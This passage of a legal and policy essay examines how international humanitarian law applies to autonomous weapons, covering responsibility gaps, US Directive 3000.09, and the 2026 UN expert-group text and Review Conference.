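US Central Command found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, killing two airmen, was not negligent. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, often leads to similar results because it judges people by what they knew or could have found out when they made a decision, not by what happened afterwards. With an autonomous weapon, that decision is usually whether to launch it. As Boulanin and Bo (2023) point out in *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems*, states agree that a machine cannot be held responsible for breaking the law. The remaining question is which people are responsible, and for what.

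### Three rules and the moment of judgement

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, most of them are also customary law, so they bind countries outside the treaty, such as the United States. The table compares when someone can apply each rule.

| Rule | What someone must judge | With a weapon a person guides | With a weapon out of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
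| Distinction | Whether the target is a combatant or a military objective | When choosing the target, and again before firing | At launch, for everything that might fit the target profile |
| Proportionality | Whether the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage | Just before firing, knowing who is nearby | At launch, from an estimate of who may be nearby later |
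| Precautions | Whether more checks are feasible, whether another weapon or target would endanger fewer civilians, and whether to cancel | Until impact, in some attacks | At launch, apart from checks that people programmed into the weapon |

None of these rules requires certainty. An attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one, but Schmitt and Thurnher think this applies only when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. They would let deployers decide before launch how much doubt to accept, with more allowed on an active battlefield than in a quiet area.

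A weapon can be lawful even if it can't recognise civilians. Schmitt, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), distinguishes unlawful weapons from unlawful uses of lawful ones. Iraq's Scud missiles were too inaccurate to use lawfully against targets in cities, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. He argues that a weapon that can't tell a tank from a bus may likewise be lawful where there are no buses, as long as its users can keep it there. This puts most of the legal burden on whoever decides where to send it.

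The extent of that burden is disputed. The ICRC (2026) says that commanders must assess in advance every strike the weapon could make, throughout the area and time in which it is active, and ensure that each would be lawful. Few people could do this for a weapon active across a town. Schmitt and Thurnher ask only whether a reasonable commander would have launched the weapon with the information available, so a commander could meet their standard even if some strikes went wrong.

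They still read the duty to take precautions fairly strictly. A commander must not use an autonomous weapon if one under human control would do the job as well, with less harm to civilians and no significant extra risk to its operator. A commander who can spare a reconnaissance drone must send it first if it could narrow down where the enemy is. The duty can also favour autonomous weapons. Heller argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that a state able to reduce civilian casualties by using an autonomous weapon instead of soldiers would have to use it.

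The duty to cancel an attack is harder to apply. It arises when it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive, but nobody can notice this if nobody is watching. A commander could therefore satisfy the rule by not knowing. It makes more sense to require the commander to justify, at launch, choosing a weapon that leaves no chance to cancel.

### What counts as one attack

Suppose a weapon destroys one vehicle and, three hours later, a second one twelve kilometres away. A single judgement at launch may cover both strikes if the whole mission is one attack, but if each strike is a separate attack, someone must have judged each of them. The treaty defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, but doesn't specify where one ends and the next begins.

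On the broad reading of "attack", each activation is one attack because the commander makes one decision. Armies already treat a bombardment with many shells as a single attack. Even Article 36 (2015), which favours a narrower reading, accepts that an attack can include several uses of force. On the narrowest reading, each shot is an attack, which could limit the use of autonomous weapons entirely, according to the Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests*.

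However, the broad reading sets no obvious limit on what counts as one attack. A weapon that searched for targets for a month would still be carrying out one attack, as would a minefield ten years after soldiers laid it. Article 36 argues that people must apply the rules to each attack in light of its circumstances, so an attack has to have limits in time and space. Otherwise, the longer a weapon could operate, the more situations one human judgement would have to cover.

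How much counts as one attack also affects proportionality. Suppose planners expect a mission to destroy ten tanks and kill six civilians, four of them beside a tank that will probably be passing through a village. Over the whole mission, they expect less than one civilian death per tank, which Schmitt and Thurnher would generally accept in intense fighting. Taken separately, the strike in the village would kill four civilians to destroy one tank. Under the broad reading, planners assess the mission as a whole, so the nine tanks in open country can offset the deaths in the village.

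Treating the launch as the attack creates a difficulty for the deployer too. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* quotes the treaty's ban on attacks "not directed at a specific military objective". The commander has directed the launch at a type of vehicle somewhere in a district, and it is hard to say which specific objective that is. Defenders can answer that a group of enemy tanks known to be in the district is specific enough. That is a good answer if the commander knows the tanks are there, but not if the commander merely hopes so.

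Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute, proposes a middle way that groups strikes by how close they are in time and space. Two hits on the same convoy a minute apart would presumably be one attack, and the two strikes three hours apart would be separate attacks. In an example the institute gives, his method yields five attacks, and none of the other definitions the institute considers yields that number.

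Kwik's approach seems the most sensible of these, but a separate attack doesn't necessarily need a separate decision. A commander who knows enough about the circumstances of each attack, as the ICRC demands, can assess several beforehand. Counting the attacks shows how many sets of circumstances the commander has to know about. If the weapon may strike at any time in four hours and anywhere in a large district, there are more sets of circumstances than anyone could assess individually.

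### An excavator in the third hour

Consider a commander who orders an operator to launch a weapon that attacks armoured vehicles in a square of farmland for four hours. Nobody can contact it after launch. In the third hour it destroys an excavator that is digging a drainage ditch, and the driver dies. There are three versions of what people knew:

- Tests showed that the weapon often mistakes excavators for armoured vehicles. The commander had read the results and had seen the excavator in that morning's reconnaissance pictures.
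- The test report contained the same warning, but the commander hadn't read it.
- The weapon had ignored every excavator in thorough tests, and a fault that nobody could have found made it attack this one.

Roughly, the people involved and their state would answer for the following.

| | Known risk | Risk they should have known about | Unforeseeable fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Nothing, if accepting the risk was lawful; otherwise possibly a war crime | Failing to take precautions, though usually not a war crime | No crime |
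| Operator | The same as the commander, if the operator knew as much | Skipping any check that was the operator's job | No crime |
| Developer | Possibly helping to commit a crime, but lawyers disagree | Poor testing or reporting, under domestic law or a contract | No crime |
| State | Reparation, if the attack was unlawful | Reparation for the failure to take precautions | Perhaps nothing, though it can choose to pay |

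Knowing about the risk doesn't make the commander guilty. If enemy tanks are about to overrun a village and no better weapon is available, the commander may be entitled to launch despite the danger to one driver. If the commander can wait an hour until the driver goes home, launching is probably unlawful.

Whether an unlawful launch is also a war crime depends on the commander's state of mind. Heller lists three that can be enough: wanting the harm, knowing that it is virtually certain, and knowing that it could happen but going ahead anyway, which lawyers call recklessness. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, whereas customary law sometimes accepts recklessness. So a commander who thought there was a one in five chance of hitting the excavator might be guilty under customary law but not under the Rome Statute.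 Schmitt and Thurnher have no doubt that an operator commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack by using a weapon that can't distinguish civilians from combatants where the two are mixed, and that anyone who ordered its use does too.

In the version with the unread report, the commander was careless, perhaps badly so. But an honest mistake rules out intent, knowledge and recklessness, and Heller says this holds even if the mistake was grossly negligent. The army can discipline or dismiss the commander, but a war crimes court would probably acquit.

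The unforeseeable fault resembles one of Heller's cases involving an ordinary weapon. A soldier fires a guided rocket at an ammunition depot, believing that only a few civilians are there. Dozens more arrive while the rocket is in flight, but the soldier has committed no crime.

Lawyers disagree most about the developer's responsibility. Heller imagines a weapon that confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it didn't know about this weakness, but the programmer who tested it did. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. Schmitt and Thurnher call the idea that designers might be liable "spurious," except when they specifically designed the system to commit a war crime.

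Heller's solution has a problem, because aiding normally requires someone else to have committed the crime, and the officer in his example hasn't. A prosecutor might have to argue that the programmer committed it through an unwitting officer. That argument would be weak if the programmer knew only that the software confused uniforms, and not that anyone would use it near a police station.

### The responsibility gap

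Critics call cases like the unforeseeable fault a responsibility gap (or accountability gap), in which the weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person had done it deliberately, but nobody is guilty. Heller quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who considers it unethical to use such weapons "unless someone can be held responsible for the decisions they make". Human Rights Watch expects gaps both for the people directly involved and for their commanders.

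A war crime requires both a prohibited act and a guilty mind. The weapon carries out the act but has no mind, and if the people involved didn't foresee the act, they can't have intended it or known about it. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) accepts that an individual can't be criminally responsible for what a weapon does unpredictably. The legal scholar Neha Jain adds that such unpredictable acts are inevitable, because programmers can't anticipate everything a weapon will meet in an open environment.

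Even if somebody foresaw the harm, a prosecutor has to prove that they did. The suspects may include the programmer, the commander, the crew, the manufacturer and the officials who reviewed or bought the weapon. Human Rights Watch warns that they could all blame each other. If the system is inherently unpredictable, it may also be impossible to say how likely a mistake was, which makes it hard to show that anyone knowingly accepted the risk.

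Heller thinks critics exaggerate these problems. Someone who deliberately programs a weapon to kill civilians will probably leave a trace in its records. Courts already have to infer what people knew from circumstantial evidence. An operator who continues to use a weapon after it has behaved unpredictably can hardly claim ignorance. The more people are involved, the greater the chance that at least one of them knew about the danger.

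The last of these replies does not cover cases where each person knows only half of what matters. The developer may know that the weapon confuses excavators with tanks but not where the army will use it, while the commander knows that an excavator is in the area but not that the weapon may mistake it for a tank. Neither knows that the driver is in danger. Spreading the work over more people makes this kind of ignorance more likely. Armies can reduce the problem by making developers report known weaknesses and commanders read the reports. But a developer or commander who fails to do this is negligent, and negligence usually falls short of a war crime.

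The reply about past behaviour also has limits. It doesn't help the first victim, and it works only if somebody finds out what went wrong. A weapon that is out of contact and destroys itself when it attacks may leave no record.

More importantly, Heller argues that ordinary war has the same gap. A soldier who destroys a Red Cross ambulance, honestly believing it to be a tank, isn't guilty of a war crime, and neither is one who shoots a child after mistaking a stuffed animal for a grenade. To count the gap against autonomous weapons, critics would have to show that these weapons cause such deaths more often than soldiers do. This seems right as a reply to anyone who wants to ban the weapons because of the gap. It is a weaker reply to anyone asking whether a person is always responsible, since Heller concedes that sometimes nobody is.

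### Commanders and states

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander is guilty if subordinates commit crimes that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. According to Heller, nearly all scholars reject treating an autonomous weapon as a subordinate under this doctrine, because a machine can't commit a crime. Treating it as one would allow a careless commander to be convicted, since "should have known" is a negligence standard.

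The doctrine still applies to the people who operate the machine. If an operator knowingly sends a weapon into a crowded market, a superior who learns of the plan and does nothing is also guilty. Prosecutors don't always need to identify the operator by name. In the Naser Orić case, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that it was enough to show that the perpetrators belonged to a unit under the superior's control. Civilian superiors, such as managers at an arms company, can also be liable, but only if they consciously disregarded clear information about the crimes.

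Heller concludes that autonomous weapons add only one small gap in responsibility, which arises when someone is guilty but can't be identified and belongs to a group outside any chain of command. But this analysis assumes a guilty subordinate. In the excavator case with the unread test report, nobody under the commander has committed a crime, so command responsibility does not apply, and the commander is responsible only for their own decision to launch.

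A state's responsibility is broader, because a claimant doesn't have to prove that any individual had a guilty mind. Pacholska (2022), in *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction*, argues that the state always remains responsible for the effects of an autonomous weapon, because a commander has to authorise its use in accordance with the law. She separately considers hypothetical weapons that could rewrite their own rules beyond a predetermined framework. She thinks it might be fairer to treat these much like organs of the state, so that their actions would count as the state's own conduct.

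State responsibility lets the driver's family hold the state to account even if every individual is innocent. But it normally requires a breach of the law, and there may have been no breach if everyone took all feasible precautions before an unforeseeable fault. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts" to deal with the accountability problem. Tort law compensates people for injuries even when no one has committed a crime.

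Some would find compensation from a state insufficient. Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, starts from the principle that when someone is killed, people must be able to hold a person accountable. She proposes "imputed accountability", which would link the legality of using a weapon to who is to blame for violations. Such a rule could ensure that a particular person has to explain the driver's death, but it would not by itself show that this person could have prevented it.

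### Whether people obey the law better

People often demand a human decision because they believe humans would obey the law better than machines. Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and never acts out of anger or fear. Real soldiers get tired, panic and go along with the group. He concedes that autonomous weapons can't yet obey the law as well as soldiers, but expects that they will eventually do better, since technology is much more likely to improve than human judgement.

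Heller argues in part that the law often requires less understanding than critics suppose. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even when asleep, so an attacker needs to recognise only the uniform, not the soldier's intentions. As evidence that machines can do this, Heller cites a Chinese company whose software sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, into a thousand categories with 94.78 percent accuracy.

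Performance on photographs of goods is weak evidence about recognising muddy soldiers half hidden by trees, and Shaya's radar experiments showed that a high score in one setting may be a poor guide to performance in another. Identifying a uniform also doesn't settle whether an attack is lawful, because soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight still wear them. Heller's criticism of human judgement has much better support, including the *Vincennes* and Patriot shootdowns. The evidence therefore undermines the belief that human decisions are reliably lawful, but it doesn't establish that a machine's output would be lawful more often.

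In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could obey the law as well as people or better. They still oppose the weapons unless a person can intervene during the engagement. They argue that the law permits soldiers to kill enemy soldiers but doesn't require them to, whereas an autonomous weapon would systematically use all the force the law allows.

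Their main example comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers. He was entitled to fire, but didn't feel like shooting a man in that state.

Heller discusses a similar incident at Anzio in the Second World War, where British soldiers scared off, instead of killing, a German who was enjoying the spring weather. Their sergeant objected that the man's friends would now learn where the British trenches were. Heller adds that a spared soldier may go on to kill others, and that anger and stress in battle do more harm than compassion does good. Shany and Shereshevsky can accept much of this because their argument depends on the soldier's freedom to refuse, whatever the motive, not on compassion.

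They make a good case for keeping people involved when the targets are people. That case has little bearing on a gun that shoots down missiles, since nobody would want to spare a missile. It also doesn't require the soldier to see the victim, because a gunner who fires at map coordinates can still refuse the order.

### Killing without a decision about the person

A related objection is that killing people violates human dignity when nobody has made a decision about them. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, wrote that a human being must "decide afresh" each time lethal force is used, because he thought killing otherwise becomes a mechanical process. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue that an autonomous weapon reduces its victim to "a data point". On this view, using the weapons would be wrong even if they killed fewer civilians than soldiers do.

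Heller replies that the people who chose the weapon's targets decided to kill, and that the weapon itself makes no decision. He also points out that much lawful force is already impersonal. The crew of a bomber at 25,000 feet know nothing about the individuals below. Soldiers sometimes fire at a place only to find out whether the enemy is there. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, can seek out any submarine within its range, and people have not generally thought it unethical. Someone killed by a shell or missile usually cannot know whether a person or a machine aimed it.

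An opponent could answer that some of these practices are wrong too. Heller's list includes American "signature strikes", in which drone crews killed groups of unidentified men because they fitted a pattern associated with terrorism. But anyone who thinks every person is owed an individual decision would also have to condemn nearly all artillery and bombing, which few critics of autonomous weapons do.

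A narrower version of the objection may survive. A weapon that hunts people singles someone out because he matches a description, and no one is there to notice if the description leaves out something important about him. A bomber crew doesn't look at the individuals below, but it doesn't sort them either. This difference is a reason for special caution about weapons that target people, but a much weaker reason to object to weapons that attack empty vehicles or radars. Sparrow himself acknowledges that if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, there would be a strong case for using them despite other ethical concerns.

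### Responsibility without control

A driver who sets out exhausted and falls asleep has no control over the car when it hits someone. He is still to blame, because he could have stayed at home and knew, or should have known, what might happen. A commander can be responsible for an autonomous attack in the same way. If he sends a weapon he doesn't understand into a town he hasn't checked, his lack of control over whom it kills is part of what he did wrong.

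Someone can be responsible for an attack that nobody controlled if they could have foreseen the danger and could have decided not to launch. Schmitt and Thurnher say that humans will always be accountable for using autonomous weapons. That is defensible if it means that somebody must always justify the launch. It doesn't follow that somebody is to blame for every death, because a commander may launch for good reasons and the weapon may then fail in a way no one could have predicted.

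A state could make commanders responsible for every strike, whatever the cause. Commanders would then have a strong reason to read test reports, check the area and keep missions short. But a commander who did all of this would sometimes take the blame for a fault nobody could have found.

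## What military policy and the UN talks require of humans

Neither US policy nor the drafts of the text that a UN expert group agreed in September 2026 require a person to approve every engagement. Both call for human judgement but leave governments considerable freedom over when people exercise it.

### The American directive

Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that "appropriate" is a flexible term and the right level can differ between weapons and kinds of fighting. People exercise this judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and they do not have to steer it or approve its shots. This is close to Horowitz's view that a commander who authorises a mission has already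 made a human decision about force.

The directive requires a launched weapon to complete its engagements within the period and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. A weapon without a radio link can only stop. Engineers therefore have to build these limits into the weapon and test them, but the directive doesn't restrict how long the period or how large the area may be.

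New autonomous weapons also need approval from senior Pentagon officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, ships or vehicles against very fast or massed attacks, as long as they engage objects and not people;
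- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

Phalanx therefore needs no senior review to shoot down missiles, but a new American weapon that worked like the Harpy would need one. The review covers a type of weapon, not a particular mission, so the commander still decides where and when to use it.

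The version that Scharre (2023) annotated covers weapons from design to use, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It leaves out mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, cyber tools and unarmed drones. Other rules govern mines, and better human control can't be the reason for excluding them, because a mine is about the clearest case of a weapon that fires with nobody in the loop.

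These rules may have changed recently. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update that was due in September. The legal scholar Aurel Sari still used the January 2023 version in a paper completed in mid-August or later.

Some suppliers have wanted stricter limits than the directive sets. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons, saying that current models were not reliable enough. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. The disagreement had practical consequences because the directive permits fully autonomous weapons after review, but a refusal like Anthropic's covers only one company's software.

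### Why setting the parameters doesn't take a weapon out of the definition

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty adopted in 1980. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch worked on "elements of an instrument", the contents of a possible agreement. The group's mandate left open whether any agreement would be binding.

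The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Under the draft, a system still fits this description if a human operator has set the parameters of its targets.

That addition settles an argument about the word "identify". The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* says the group had debated for two years whether the word belonged in the definition. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the chair's team added the sentence about parameters when they put the word back. Without that sentence, a government could have claimed that whoever wrote the target profile had identified the targets, so its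 weapon wasn't autonomous.

The same draft treats parameters as a means of human control. It asks states to make sure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. It also has measures that resemble Wood's conditions:

- The weapon must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, for instance by learning during the mission.
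- People must be able to deactivate it in time, or it must be able to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- It should operate only within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

The second measure matters for weapons that nobody can contact. Because the draft says "and/or", a reliable timer would be enough, even without a working link.

The draft's definition and its list of limits are compatible. A weapon can choose its own targets, as the definition describes, while the limits restrict which targets it can reach. Similarly, a guard dog loose in a fenced yard chooses whom to chase but can reach only people inside the fence.

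If setting parameters took a weapon out of the definition, the rules about how to set parameters well would also apply to no existing autonomous weapon, since they all have parameters that somebody set.

The draft thus supports part of each position in the wider debate. It includes limits that deployers can choose as a way to exercise control, but under its definition the machine still makes the selection. Setting limits does not by itself make an attack acceptable, because the draft also prohibits using a weapon if its effects can't be anticipated and limited as the law requires. A deployer who restricts the weapon to a small area but has no idea how often it mistakes tractors for tanks could fail that test in farmland.

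### A column of tanks or any tank

The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), nearly 130 countries had agreed on the text, but it was not yet public when the Netherlands announced the agreement the next day. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has since listed the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

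Paragraph 25 contains the definition. Shortly before the adoption, in den Bosch put on record how the group understood it. Software produced the UN transcript of his explanation, and the UN warns that the transcript is not an official record. Individual words may be wrong, but the general sense is clear.

In den Bosch said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition, so it doesn't matter what a system was designed for or what its main function is. He then explained an exception for a "specific group of targets", meaning a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they choose only a class of targets and the system determines which objects in it to engage, the exception does not apply and the weapon falls under the definition.

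| What people choose | What the weapon chooses | On the chair's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One tank that a gunner has seen | The path to the tank | Outside the definition |
| A column of ten tanks that a drone has filmed | Which of the ten each munition hits | Outside, through the exception |
| Any tank in a certain valley | Which objects count as tanks, and which to hit | Inside the definition |

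The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes nearly the same exception for "specific target groups", and the United States has designed weapons that fit it. CNAS (2021) gives the example of ATACMS, a missile designed to carry six BAT submunitions up to 190 miles and release them over a group of vehicles that people had selected. Each BAT then searched for an armoured vehicle and attacked it without human intervention.

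The American and UN approaches differ on a missile that can find tanks by itself but that a crew fires at one particular tank. The United States considers the missile semi-autonomous when used that way, and autonomous if the crew sends it to loiter and look for tanks. In den Bosch said that any system with the relevant capability is included when someone uses it. Taken literally, that would cover the missile in both cases, although the exception for specific targets seems to exclude it when the crew fires it at a particular tank.

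Several delegations thought the exception was too wide. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that week's discussion, Ireland called it a loophole. An operator's assessment of a target or group gets less reliable the longer a system operates and the further it travels, but the exception did not account for time or distance. Brazil proposed an addition to deal with this, and Panama described the addition as a reference to the moment and circumstances of the attack. New Zealand wanted the exception read narrowly.

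Bangladesh asked to replace the chair's phrase "a specific group of targets" with "a group of specific targets". It thought the chair's wording might let a system pick out individual targets within a broader category, whereas its own wording would require a human to have determined each one. South Korea thought it could accept the chair's wording if everyone understood it the same way, and in den Bosch explained how to understand it. His explanation ruled out classes of targets, which answered much of Bangladesh's objection.

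He did not answer Ireland's. Suppose a drone films ten tanks on a road at noon, and a crew launches a weapon at them. By two o'clock the tanks have scattered, and a convoy of lorries carrying excavators is on the same road. The crew chose a specific group, but a weapon that can't recognise those ten tanks has to look for anything similar. It is now searching for a class of target, although nobody has changed its instructions. The exception is convincing if the weapon reaches the tanks within minutes, but much less so if it takes two hours.

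### Control over the weapon or over its effects

Earlier drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but in the last week the wording became "control and human judgment". According to a second transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel supported the change because the old phrase might suggest that somebody has to control the system continuously while it operates. Israel argued that people might instead exercise judgement through the system's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it.

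Singapore objected to a proposal that people should keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". It said this would contradict the notion of autonomy, and gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a human is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. The example works for a ship's gun facing supersonic missiles, but it doesn't justify the same freedom for a drone that searches a district for hours. A person would have plenty of time to intervene in that case, and the obstacle is the lack of a communications link.

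In the Red Cross's view, humanitarian law requires humans to control a weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack. It agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. Somebody could control the effects without watching the weapon, so the Red Cross is fairly close to Wood on this point.

Participants in the UN talks disagreed about how strict the limits on autonomous weapons should be. The Red Cross wanted every listed measure to be compulsory for every autonomous weapon, though the details could vary. It pointed out that the measures were already a minimum and set no maximum area or duration. Canada did not see the measures as obligations that all applied together, and wanted states to choose among them according to the context. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would turn essential safeguards into options.

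The draft under discussion had also dropped a limit on the number of engagements, which the Red Cross, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked the group to restore. The Red Cross also wanted to bring back a restriction to "military objectives by nature". A tank is a military objective by nature, whereas a farmhouse becomes one only if soldiers use it, and becomes civilian again after they leave. A weapon designed to target tanks is therefore much less likely to hit something that has lost its military character since launch. In March 2026, the Red Cross had warned of a trend towards looser limits on where, and against what, armed forces may use autonomous weapons.

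In the same United Nations transcript as the chair's explanation, Turkey gave one of the narrowest readings of the text. It said that the references to control and human judgement created no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey understood the measure on mission parameters, apparently paragraph 36(d) by then, to allow autonomous functions within parameters a human had authorised beforehand, including for navigation and self-protection. It also opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a binding agreement.

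Turkey is right that requiring control over autonomous weapons doesn't mean banning them, and the Red Cross agrees that constant direct control isn't necessary. Self-protection is a harder case, because anyone who deploys an uncrewed boat that may use force to protect itself has authorised attacks whose targets depend on who approaches the boat, much as with the patrol boats that return fire within two seconds.

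Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that human control was important for complying with humanitarian law, but that states should decide its forms and methods. It saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions, according to the meeting's transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. On this view, a state could count the choice of a petrol station before launch as human control over the drone in Zaporizhzhia. That would be defensible for the choice of destination, but nobody could supervise the drone's approach.

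Like Russia, the United States opposes binding rules, though it has its own policy on human judgement. During the talks it proposed tying the text to the international law that applies in armed conflict. The UK supported the proposal, and Robert in den Bosch used similar words when he summarised the final text.

Campaigners want firmer limits. A News reports that Stop Killer Robots would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and restrict the rest. Like the Red Cross, it would not ban every autonomous weapon. Its proposal could allow an anti-missile gun but not a drone programmed to hunt soldiers, however carefully its deployer chose the area.

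When he presented the adopted report, in den Bosch said it required control and human judgement, specified how people exercise them, and included relevant measures, which he did not list individually. Austria told the same United Nations meeting that the outcome was well below its expectations. It said important paragraphs had disappeared and a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. It still considered the text a solid basis for negotiations.

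### Verifying a target that nobody has found yet

A commander who must exercise judgement before launch also has to verify the targets. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that each target is a military objective. The Red Cross suggests that users of autonomous weapons must complete this check before launch, but Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this is not possible.

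He divides verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and establishing which particular person or object is the target. A crew attacking a bridge can do all four before firing. If they send a weapon to find tanks in a valley, they can establish that enemy tanks are lawful targets, test how reliably the weapon recognises them, and gather information about the valley. But they can't establish which particular object the weapon will attack, because nobody has found it yet.

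Sari concludes that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object and continues after activation until someone or something has identified it. This also affects proportionality, because that rule applies to attacks on military objectives, so the target has to be verified first. If people can't finish verifying a target at launch, they can't finish weighing the civilian harm of attacking it either. Setting a limit on civilian harm in advance, as Schmitt and Thurnher propose, would then be only part of the judgement, and the rest would be left to the weapon.

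Sari also thinks that even a fully autonomous weapon does not select its targets alone, because people have already narrowed down the candidates before it takes off. He would base a definition less on words like "identify" and "select" and more on how an operator and a system divide the work.

This is more precise than saying that either the deployer or the machine chooses the target, but it leaves a legal difficulty. Under the UN draft, humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines. If part of the duty remains after launch and no person can reach the weapon, people can fulfil that part only through checks they have built into it. One could conclude that people may use the weapon only where those checks are good enough. Using a seeker that recognises warships on an empty sea seems reasonable on that basis. A drone that has to determine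 whether a van belongs to an army would need far better checks than a match with a picture of a van.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The treaty's members meet for a full review every five years. Supporters of binding rules hoped that the conference in Geneva from November 16 to 20, 2026, would start negotiations. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, including 66 treaty members, that had said they were ready to negotiate based on the experts' text. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

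Countries at the UN talks decide by consensus, so a large majority isn't enough. According to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, as cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, most countries supported a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop".

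The meeting ended early on Saturday, November 21, with a mandate for two more years of work. The expert group is to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding agreement was still open. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude such an agreement by the end of 2026.

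The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. It again called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and for restrictions on others. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate", Yeni Şafak reported. Meanwhile, existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons, and each government decides how long and over how large an area its forces may let a weapon search for targets.
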